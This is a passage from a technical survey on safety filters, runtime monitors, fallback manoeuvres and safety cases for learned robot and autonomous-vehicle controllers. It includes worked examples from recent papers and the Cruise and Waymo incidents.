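Tracking errors can also make a safe situation look dangerous. In *DODGER*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculated barrier values for a humanoid robot walking among five pedestrians. The robot's policy had learned from a barrier function in training but ran without a filter. The lowest value dropped below zero on three occasions, although the robot hit nobody. In two of them, the tracker had misjudged the outline of nearly stationary people and given them a false speed. A filter using those readings could have made the robot brake or swerve to avoid movement that wasn't happening.

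### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* can find the limit exactly, so nobody has to guess a formula for it. It works backwards from collisions to find the set of all states from which the robot might be unable to avoid one, given limits on how the robot and the obstacle can move. A filter based on this set interferes as little as possible because it acts only at the set's boundary.

The calculation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. If each quantity can take 100 values, a state with three quantities has a million combinations and a state with five has ten billion. Two vehicles with five quantities each have $10^{20}$ combinations.

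*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) raises another problem. Engineers calculate the safe set in advance for one fixed environment, but a robot detects obstacles only as it drives. When a new obstacle comes into view, for example at a blind corner, the safe set can shrink so suddenly that the robot is already outside it.

A neural network can approximate the answer quickly, but without the guarantee. Park and colleagues compared their trained critic's estimate of the unsafe states with an exact calculation for a simple simulated car that always drove at 1 m/s. The critic identified 94.7 per cent of the unsafe states. If it served as a filter, it would let the car enter the other 5.3 per cent.

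### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A filter that allowed for everything other drivers might do would never let a car drive on a public road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed allowing only for the worst behaviour that can reasonably be expected of them. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, give way instead of insisting on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

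For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula holds if the rear car accelerates at no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$ before it responds and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. The brackets with a plus sign turn a negative result into zero.

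If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is half a second, and the three limits are 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the safe gap is about 40 m. If the gap becomes smaller than that, the rear car has to brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car keeps to its assumed limit and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer-checked proof to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

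If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the rear car would need a gap of about 65 m. The designers could assume that any car might stop this suddenly, but the required gaps would then prevent normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, since choosing them means deciding how much risk to accept.

RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. The five rules also cover only part of good driving, and none of them would keep a car out of an empty construction zone.

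### Switching to a backup controller

The *Simplex* architecture hands control to a different program rather than correcting individual commands. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a capable but untrusted controller (here a neural network), a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller often only stops the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't have to be able to do the network's job.

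The monitor needs to identify the states from which the safe controller can still recover. In the barrier example, handing over 0.9 m from the obstacle would be too late for even a perfect braking program. Switching back also needs care, because repeated switching between the two controllers can make the machine unstable.

Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions in isolated partitions of one chip, so that a slow or hacked network couldn't delay the monitor. In tests on a pendulum and a small rover, a backup controller prevented failures caused by the network. The partitioning guards against software faults, but it can't correct a false distance reading if the monitor relies on the same lidar as the network.

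A filter can avoid handing over too late by testing the backup manoeuvre before accepting each command. In *model predictive shielding*, the filter simulates the policy's command for one step, followed by the backup manoeuvre until the robot has stopped. If the simulated run is safe, the robot carries out the command. If not, it carries out the backup manoeuvre that passed the test one step earlier. The robot therefore always has a safe backup, provided the simulation matches reality. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this method with two related ones that also rely on a backup manoeuvre.

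### What filters achieved in tests

The table shows results from 2026 for policies trained by reinforcement learning. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a physical, camera-guided robot in three places with people walking around. The other tests were simulations.

| Test | Filter | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Progress without and with filter |
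|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, 20 moving obstacles | Barrier function | 19.4% of runs | 10.8% of runs | 80.6% and 89.2% of runs reached the goal |
| Yoo and colleagues, physical robot | Network imitating a barrier filter | 18 of 30 runs | 7 of 30 runs | 0 and 2 runs timed out |
| Xu and colleagues, city traffic | Barrier function, one step ahead | 1.39 per km | 0.61 per km | 0.87 and 0.91 arrivals per second |
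| Xu and colleagues, city traffic | Model predictive shielding | 1.39 per km | 0 | 0.87 and 1.18 arrivals per second |
| Xu and colleagues, city traffic | Barrier function checked until all cars stop | 1.39 per km | 0 | 0.87 and 1.20 arrivals per second |

Although Kim's robot could change its velocity instantly, the filter prevented fewer than half of the collisions. Kim attributes the rest to filter conditions that conflict when several people approach at once, and to the use of a theory that assumes continuous control on a controller that acts ten times a second. Adding a barrier term to the training reward helped less, cutting the collision rate from 19.4 to 15.6 per cent. With both the filter and the barrier term, the rate was 9.8 per cent.

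Yoo and colleagues' filter is itself a neural network, trained to copy a conventional barrier filter that received positions from a simulator. The robot would then need only its camera and its own speed. They tested the filter with three navigation policies, only one of which was trained by reinforcement learning. Across all three, runs with a collision fell from 51 to 19 out of 90, while timeouts rose from 2 to 9. The filter thus made the robot slower or more hesitant in some places, but far more runs succeeded overall.

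No proof covers such a network, and the filter it copied also allowed some collisions. In simulation, 47 per cent of runs without a filter had a collision, compared with 14 per cent with the network and 8.5 per cent with the original filter. Yoo and colleagues had deliberately limited the original to people seen in the last three camera frames. Without the margin for sudden changes in walking speed, the network's collisions with people rose from 10.8 to 15.3 per cent of runs. The researchers trained a separate filter for each of the three places, so its performance elsewhere is unknown.

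Xu and colleagues chose policies from early in training that drove fast and crashed often. All the filters that looked only one step ahead still allowed collisions, and each collision followed a moment when no command within the car's limits satisfied the filter. The filters that checked a complete braking manoeuvre allowed no collisions in 60 one-minute runs. More cars also reached their destinations, because fewer crashed on the way.

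Among the better filters, model predictive shielding ordered the backup manoeuvre 65.7 times per 1,000 vehicle steps, while Xu and colleagues' own filter ordered it 3.3 times because it usually found a smaller correction. The worst filter cut collisions only to 1.22 per km and also reduced arrivals to 0.75 per second, so misplaced caution can slow traffic without making it much safer.

These perfect records come from a simulator that moves cars by the same equations the filter uses for its predictions. The cars also share their exact positions and routes without delay, and there are no pedestrians. In another test, Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at a German roundabout with filtered policies. The median trip fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, with no collisions. But the policies entered about half the time when the next car was only 1.4 seconds away, while people usually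 waited for a gap of nearly four seconds. The filter allows any entry it can prove safe, even if the car with right of way has to brake. On a real roundabout, that car might have a human driver who doesn't brake.

A policy can also come to depend on its filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a policy trained only with filtered commands "degrades markedly" when the filter is removed. Its training had never included the results of its own bad commands. Xu and colleagues trained a policy further, subtracting reward whenever their filter corrected it. After this training, collisions with the filter off fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per km. The penalty is worth adding because a filter may fail or miss something.

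### How independent is Waymo's checker?

Waymo checks every path its Driver proposes with what it calls an independent onboard validation layer. The layer tests the path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", and Waymo describes it as a hard backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says the layer is itself AI-based and incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is not purely a set of hand-written rules. The company gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a path or misses a dangerous one.

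According to Waymo, the decoder that generates the car's path also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Both the path and the signals depend on the same encoders for information about the scene. If an encoder misses a person, the decoder may generate a path through them, and a check that relies on those signals may approve it. The validation layer could also use raw lidar data or a separate detector, which would catch some of these errors, but it is unclear from Waymo's descriptions whether it does.

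A checker, like a redundant sensor, can lose most of its value if it shares errors with the system it backs up. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in ten million decisions. If a tenth of the planner's errors come from a perception mistake that also causes the checker to miss the danger, a dangerous path gets through about once in 100,000 decisions, a hundred times as often.

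Full independence would require different sensors, different software and different training data. A simple lidar-based checker comes close for solid objects, because it only has to detect that something is in the way. But it can't detect whether a school bus has its red lights on. That takes a camera and probably a trained network, which may make the same mistakes as the planner's network. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and drove into closed lanes despite having a validation layer, presumably because the layer either misclassified the scene too or didn't treat those paths as violations. A checker can be more independent for collisions than for traffic rules, so it would help if companies reported its performance on the two separately.

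### What to do after an override

The methods above mostly treat a stationary machine as safe. Xu and colleagues' filter, for example, approves a command if all the vehicles can then brake to a stop without touching. This assumption suits a warehouse robot, which can usually wait in an aisle until someone clears the way.

A car that stops in a freeway lane is an obstacle. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 m to stop, and may not see the stopped car in time if it is just past a bend. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually better, but the car may have to cross several lanes to get there. Changing lanes is harder than staying in lane, and if the car is stopping because a sensor has failed, it has to do so with only the sensors that still work.

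A drone cannot simply brake and wait. It can hover only until its battery runs out, and only with a working position estimate and enough undamaged propellers. If its power is cut, it falls, as two of Amazon's drones did in Oregon. Otherwise it must find a clear spot and land, which also depends on sensors, and it can hit something as it descends, as Amazon's test drone did when it hit the cart.

Designers can reduce these problems by having the machine keep a fallback ready at all times. A car could continually update a path to the shoulder, and a drone could track the nearest clear landing spot. Designers also need to decide what cancels the fallback, because an impact may make a previously safe path unsafe.

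### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

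The collision may have been very hard to avoid, since another car had thrown her into the taxi's lane moments before. The dragging was a separate failure. According to Cruise's recall filing of November 2023, the collision detection software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is reasonable after a minor side impact, but with a person under the car, the only safe choice was to stay still. It isn't clear from the filing whether this software was learned or hand-written.

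Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that one of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's legs after the impact. The car briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person. Most of the filters described above would probably not have helped, because they measure the gap between the vehicle and tracked objects. With no tracked person in the way, they would have classed a slow move to the kerb as safe.

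The car had detected a pedestrian before the impact and then lost track of her. A simple rule could have used that fact by requiring the car to stay still after hitting a person until the software or a remote operator had established where the person was. On a city street, a false alarm would block a lane for a few minutes. On a freeway, it could cause another crash, so there the car would also need hazard lights, a fast response from the operator and a way to warn approaching traffic.

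Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

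## Can a robot tell when its policy should not be trusted?

A fallback manoeuvre helps only if it is needed and starts in time. Many robots therefore run a *monitor* alongside the policy. This program raises an alarm when the policy's commands may be unreliable. It can check for a faulty sensor, a scene unlike the training data, or signs that the policy is about to fail.

A sensor fault, unfamiliar input and danger can each occur without the others. A car waiting at a red light with mud on one camera has a sensor fault but is in no danger. A policy trained without examples of purple lorries may still pass one safely. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, they had detected the buses and the scene was ordinary, so a check for faults or unfamiliar input would probably have found nothing wrong.

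### Checking a sensor against motion and other sensors

A robot's own movement predicts what its sensors should measure next. If the lidar measures a distance $d_{t-1}$ to a wall and the robot drives towards it at speed $v$, the next reading should be about $d_{t-1}-v\,\Delta t$. The difference between the actual reading and this prediction is the *residual*:

$$r_t=d_t-(d_{t-1}-v\,\Delta t).$$

Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s and takes ten readings a second, and its lidar freezes at 4 m. The residual is then 10 cm in every cycle, always in the same direction. Ordinary noise partly cancels out over several readings, but these residuals add up to half a metre in half a second.

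The check is less reliable if the object ahead can move, because a person walking away at 1 m/s also stays 4 m from the robot. It misses a constant bias, since an extra half metre in every distance cancels out in the subtraction. Slow drift is also hard to catch. An error that grows by 1 cm a second adds only 1 mm per reading but reaches half a metre in 50 seconds. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which covers faults in drones' position estimates, cites research that identifies stuck and drifting sensors as particularly difficult.

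Kalman filters compute residuals like this whenever they correct a position estimate, so a monitor can use them with little extra computation. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes tests that disturbed the satellite positioning of a drone that used a DRL policy. Oscillating disturbances clearly raised the residuals, but simple additive ones produced residuals that largely overlapped with the expected range. A threshold would therefore miss many of the additive disturbances or raise many false alarms.

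A second sensor can reveal a constant bias, because the two distances disagree. With only two sensors, the monitor can't determine which is wrong, but it can use the shorter distance and slow the robot down. Two working sensors can also disagree if the software has the wrong angle or position for one of them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists vibration that shifts sensors relative to each other and temperature changes that alter their calibration as causes. Sensors can also agree when both are wrong, for example when fog makes them miss the same car.

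### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Novelty detectors give each input a score that should be higher the less it resembles the training data. One method summarises each input as a list of numbers $z$ and measures its distance from the training average $\mu$, in units of normal variation:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each number usually varies and how the numbers vary together. If a single feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 9 is a distance of 4 from the average.

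An *autoencoder* is a network trained to compress an input and then rebuild it. It should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a score of how unfamiliar an input is. Some autoencoders also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well, so those inputs get low scores.

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained for the same task from different starting weights or samples of data. Their outputs tend to be similar where training data were plentiful and differ elsewhere. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses an ensemble of critics, with the variance of their reward estimates as the score. However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and the variance would then be low even though the estimates are wrong. Variation between proposed actions also isn't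 always a warning. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that some policies' actions vary greatly from one moment to the next, as they might if a robot could pass a pillar equally well on either side.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. It used ten policies for each of six environments, which were simulated control tasks and a video game. The main comparison covered four problems: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings, and an actuator that repeats or holds an old command.

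The table compares six of the detectors by their *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty moment a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI (the team's own) | A change of state that is unusual for the command given | 0.958 |
| PEDM | Prediction errors of an ensemble of motion models | 0.917 |
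| Single motion model | Prediction error | 0.911 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between the models' predictions | 0.864 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.861 |
| Distance from the average | Readings far from normal | 0.827 |

Comparing a prediction with what happened worked better than comparing several predictions with each other. ACTI combines a network that predicts the next state with one that works backwards to the previous state. The backward network did not clearly help, so Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward one.

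Even ACTI flagged 12.8 per cent of normal moments when set to catch 95 per cent of faulty ones. In another test, on a mobile robot, *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports a 6 per cent false-alarm rate at the same detection level for a method that combines forecasting, reconstruction and uncertainty.

ACTI's largest gain came from averaging its score over 20 steps. A robot that issues 20 commands a second needs a full second to collect that much data, so the alarm may come late. Delayed readings are also a problem, because a reading from a few steps earlier can look plausible on its own. Mittag and colleagues left delays out of the main comparison because they could not control the severity of the delays consistently in four of the six environments.

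Researchers often test detectors by comparing scores after a fault with scores from earlier in the run. Many scores rise naturally during a run, so this comparison can make a detector look good when it has only measured the passage of time. Tested this way, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find faults in runs that had none. The results in the table avoid this problem by comparing each faulty moment with the same moment in a matching normal run.

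### What conformal prediction guarantees

A score becomes an alarm only when someone sets a threshold. *Conformal prediction* sets it using scores from normal runs that were not used for training. With $n$ such scores and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the score at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. The next score $S_{n+1}$ then satisfies

$$\Pr(S_{n+1}\le q)\ge1-\alpha.$$

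With 99 calibration scores and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new score comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being at or below the threshold.

The proof assumes that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network. But this kind of guarantee limits only false alarms in normal conditions, not missed failures, so even a detector that outputs random numbers can satisfy it.

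Distribution shift breaks conformal prediction's assumption that calibration data and new data are exchangeable. Suppose a robot predicts where museum visitors will be one second later, and calibration shows that 95 per cent end up within 0.4 m of the prediction. If a school class then runs through the hall, a far smaller share may end up within that distance, although the software still reports 95 per cent. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls such violations all too common. The robot can also cause the shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that wider safety margins change the control policies, which can change future scores and invalidate the guarantee.

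Recalibrating with data from the new conditions can restore coverage. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), regions meant to contain 90 per cent of pedestrians' future paths contained 90.9 per cent on average in five new places, after calibration on half of the test data from each place. When the method was calibrated on slow cars and tested on fast ones, coverage rose to 99.8 per cent because the fast cars drove straighter. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but calibrating on the predictable fast cars and testing on slow ones could well have lowered coverage.

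In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) adjusted the threshold without labelled data from the new conditions. This recovered some of the lost coverage in image-recognition tests but made the predictions less specific. For a robot, that would mean larger areas to avoid, which makes freezing more likely.

### InFeR: detecting trouble and backing out

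In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) built detection and recovery into two camera-based policies for a four-legged robot. Both policies learned by imitation, not DRL, and only from successful drives. DECISION follows paths and learned from 30 hours of human steering. GNM heads for a place shown in a photograph.

The team retrained each policy to compress its camera input $o$ into a short list of numbers $z$, from which it produces the steering command $a$. Training maximises

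$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(a\mid z)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z\mid o)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\right].$$

The first term rewards copying the human's command. The second, a KL divergence, penalises summaries whose distribution $q(z\mid o)$ differs from a standard bell curve, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Training therefore keeps the summaries of familiar images close to that curve but does not constrain those of unfamiliar images. When the robot runs, the KL term serves as the alarm score. For a summary that is a single number with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, the score is $m^2/2$, so a mean of 0.5 scores 0.125 and a mean of 3 scores 4.5.

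Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from normal drives cut into segments. If a segment lasted ten seconds and $\alpha$ were 5 per cent, the guarantee would still allow a false alarm about every 200 seconds. Neighbouring segments of one drive share the same place and lighting, so it is doubtful that the segments are exchangeable. Wang and colleagues argue that they are, because the segments do not overlap.

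After an alarm, the software calculates which parts of the image contributed most to the score. If they are on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent movements in reverse. If the score stays high after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and asks for help.

The team ran 20 physical trials for each combination of failure type and policy, starting the failure after about eight seconds of normal operation. They counted a failure as handled if the robot recovered, or asked for help where recovery was impossible. The last column shows results for DECISION with random recovery moves.

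| Failure | Policy | Detected | Handled | Handled with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera images | GNM | 20 | 20 | – |
| Black camera images | DECISION | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | DECISION | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Blocked path with a way out nearby | DECISION | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | GNM | 18 | 14 | – |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | DECISION | 18 | 17 | 11 |
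| Goal that cannot be reached | GNM | 20 | 19 | – |

Close moving obstacles were the only type that either policy failed to detect, and they also leave the least time for a second attempt. With two misses in 20 trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. DECISION took 2.2 seconds on average from detection to recovery, and GNM took 8.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that GNM's coarser image features made it harder to locate the obstacle. The results don't include how close the robot came to the obstacle.

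Random moves were enough for black images, where the only correct outcome was to ask for help, but they handled six fewer moving obstacles than moves based on locating the problem. Even with black images, the robot took five or ten seconds after detection to ask for help. This delay is tolerable for a slow robot, but a car should start its fallback at once. Backing up is also risky, because the three cameras together cover only 140 degrees and someone may have stepped in behind the robot.

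### Predicting failure directly

Unfamiliar input may be a poor predictor of bad driving. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, used recorded drives to test monitors for VAD, one of the weaker end-to-end models on Bench2Drive. They counted a failure if VAD's planned path averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's over three seconds, or caused a collision that the human's path avoided. By that definition, VAD failed in 31 per cent of 5,119 frames.

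Unfamiliarity scores for images and scenes predicted these failures no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53. A small network trained on examples of failure reached an AUROC of 0.90 using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the path VAD had planned. Adding VAD's internal data did not improve the predictions. Excluding the 20 per cent of frames with the highest predicted risk reduced the failure rate from 31 to 17 per cent.

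The team defined failure partly by the planned path, which makes failure easier to predict. Predicting whether the path would pass within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian was harder, with a score of about 0.70. Some high scores also came from recognising turns, where errors are common. Within sharp turns, the monitors could barely distinguish wrong headings from right ones. Novelty did predict errors for a different network, which draws lane maps, with AUROCs of up to 0.73.

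In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor to predict collisions up to three seconds ahead for Apollo, a modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The monitor uses the objects Apollo detects, their predicted paths, Apollo's own plan and its control commands. When set to flag 1 per cent of safe frames, it caught 54 per cent of the dangerous frames at an intersection but only 18 per cent when other cars cut in on a highway. A simple time-to-collision rule caught 1.6 per cent at the intersection and none on the highway. The team then searched the simulator for cases the monitor got wrong and retrained it on them, which raised the highway figure to 22 per cent.

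### Finding out what broke

An alarm alone doesn't show which part is broken. In the apartment tests described earlier, success fell to about 20 per cent when one of the robot's turning commands stopped working. If software could identify which command had failed, the robot could use the other one to turn the long way round.

*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. A diagnosis program gets the policy, a simulator and a record of the states the agent passed through. It can calculate what the policy would have commanded in each state and simulate the outcome. If the policy commanded a left turn but the next state matches a right turn, the program has a likely explanation for the fault.

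The benchmark contains thousands of runs in seven standard environments, including balancing a pole, driving a simplified taxi and playing Pong. In each run, a fault replaces some of the policy's actions with others, at every step or at random. Random faults are harder to diagnose because the agent behaves normally in between. Chance in the environment also makes diagnosis harder. For example, an unexpected move in the FrozenLake game may be caused by a fault or by the slippery ice.

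All of these faults affect actions, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a program can identify a broken sensor. Natan and colleagues report no scores for any diagnosis method, and none of the environments resembles one where a physical robot moves among people. The benchmark defines the problem and supplies test data, but there is no evidence yet that anyone can solve it for a navigation robot.

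### Ten false alarms for each real one

Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal checks. It checks once a minute, and a failure occurs once in 1,000 minutes. In 1,000 minutes it raises about one real alarm and ten false ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.99\times0.001}{0.99\times0.001+0.01\times0.999}\approx0.09.$$

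False alarms outnumber real ones by more when failures are rarer. At one failure per 100,000 minutes, the same monitor gives about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

For robotaxis, the effect of false alarms depends on who handles them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars in February, with about 70 remote staff on duty at any time. The staff answer the cars' requests for advice but don't watch the cars continuously. If all 3,000 cars were driving with this monitor, they would produce about 30 false alarms a minute, or one every two minutes and 20 seconds for each member of staff. (Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to around 4,000 to 4,500 by October.) If each car instead stopped in its lane at every alarm, the false alarms would become a hazard.

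Requests for remote help can also surge far above the average. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. The cars can treat these as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in requests, a backlog, and delays that added to the congestion. If 100 requests arrive each minute and 70 staff each handle one per minute, 300 cars are waiting after ten minutes. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

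If a delivery drone landed at every alarm, about 10 per cent of normal ten-minute flights would end in an unnecessary landing, assuming errors are independent. Amazon reports 6,000 flights a day, so that rate would mean over 500 unnecessary landings a day at unprepared sites. With ten false alarms for each real one, landing every time reduces total harm only if a landing is less than about a tenth as dangerous as flying on after a real alarm.

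A person supervising a car for an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week and a real alarm every two or three weeks. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), a paper on monitoring software agents, cites research showing that repeated false warnings can erode trust and make people less willing to respond. If the supervisor starts ignoring half of the alarms, at most half of the failures will be prevented, even if the monitor detects 99 per cent of them.

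Designers can wait for several warnings in a row before raising an alarm, but this misses more failures. At the setting that flagged 5 per cent of safe frames, Cheng and colleagues' monitor detected 81 per cent of highway crashes when one warning was enough and 35 per cent when it needed ten in a row. Waiting also removes fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because glare that causes one false warning is usually still there in the next frame.

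A milder response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. If a warehouse robot only slows down for ten seconds at each alarm, one false alarm every 100 minutes affects less than 0.2 per cent of its working time. A car could leave a larger gap when a warning is weak and use the full fallback only for a strong one.

### Which failures leave time to act

A monitor is useful only if it detects a problem early enough for the robot to respond before impact. The robot in the earlier stopping example takes 1.3 seconds to react and stop. If its monitor needs one second of data before raising an alarm, the robot needs 2.3 seconds in total.

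Monitors can usually catch a dead camera, a frozen lidar on a moving robot or a blocked path in time, especially at low speed. They can also give some warning of conflicts that build up gradually. Cheng and colleagues' monitor gave an average of about two seconds' warning for the crashes it detected at the stricter setting. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds can stop from 27 mph, but from 65 mph it only slows to 38 mph. A human supervisor could need the whole two seconds to react, so the response has to be automatic.

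*Dual Stress* (2026) tested full braking in response to alarms from a monitor for a classical planner. In 85 simulated scenarios that had ended in collision, braking from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of the crashes. The test did not include the same braking at times without an alarm, so it is unclear how much the alarm's timing contributed.

A monitor that looks further ahead can also intervene needlessly more often. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor that looked one step ahead wrongly rejected 1 per cent of normal driving, compared with 8 per cent at four steps and 11 per cent at six. The rate fell back to 2 per cent at eight steps.

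Some failures look normal until the robot hits something. A small constant sensor bias passes the motion check, and a second sensor reveals the bias only if that sensor doesn't share the error. A slightly delayed reading looks like a correct one. If the policy misjudges a familiar scene, a novelty detector won't flag it, and a failure predictor helps only if it was trained on similar mistakes. Even a perfect monitor can't warn of a child behind a parked car until the child is visible.

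## What evidence would justify putting a learned controller into service?

Some failures give a monitor no warning, so an operator needs evidence that such failures will be rare before putting the controller into service. Engineers organise this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions. The case starts with that claim, lists the hazards that could make it false, and addresses each hazard with an argument and evidence.

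### A safety case for one robot

Suppose a warehouse operator wants to run 50 robots, each with a DRL planner and a certified safety scanner. The safety claim is that a robot seriously injures someone less than once per million operating hours. The operating conditions are one building with a flat, dry floor, a top speed of 1.5 m/s, loads that stay within the robot's outline, and trained adults on foot.

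Supporting the claim through operating experience alone would take about 3 million hours without a serious injury. With each robot running 20 hours a day, the fleet totals 365,000 hours a year, so this would take about eight years, which is too long. The engineers therefore split the claim into parts they can check sooner.

| Hazard | Argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
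| Someone stands in the aisle ahead | The scanner stops the robot whatever the planner commands | Scanner certificate, stopping distances measured with a full load | Worn brakes, or a person who keeps walking towards the robot |
| Someone steps out from between racks | The planner slows down before each gap | Repeated trials with a moving dummy | Gaps unlike those in training and trials |
| A load sticks out above the scan plane | Staff measure each load before departure | Records of the checks | A load that shifts on the way |
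| The robot restarts with someone against it | Only a person can restart it | Tests of the restart circuit | Staff who restart it without looking |
| An update changes the planner | Engineers repeat the trials for each version | Results for that version | A deadline that cuts the trials short |

The weakest point is the gap between the racks, because there a person's safety depends on the learned planner. Suppose that once every 500 robot hours someone steps out too close for a robot at full speed to stop, and is seriously injured if the planner hasn't already slowed the robot. To keep serious injuries to one per million robot hours, the planner may fail in at most one of 2,000 such encounters. Showing this takes about 6,000 independent trials without a failure, and the trials must be repeated for each new version of the planner.

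A hand-written speed limit of 0.5 m/s near every gap on the map would remove most of this burden. At that speed, the robot from the earlier stopping calculation needs only 23 cm to stop. The safety argument would then depend on the map, which becomes wrong when someone stacks pallets in a new place. But a supervisor can check a map, unlike a network, by walking round the building.

### A vehicle that passed its developers' tests

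In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) worked through most of a safety case for a simulated delivery vehicle steered by a deep reinforcement learning (DRL) policy. The vehicle had to reach its destination before its energy ran out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. They propose that a separate verification team write its own test plan, which the developers don't see.

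| Test | Trials | Reached goal in time (%) | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | – | at least 60 | at most 20 | at most 10 |
| Developers, random starts | 1,000 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 7.6 |
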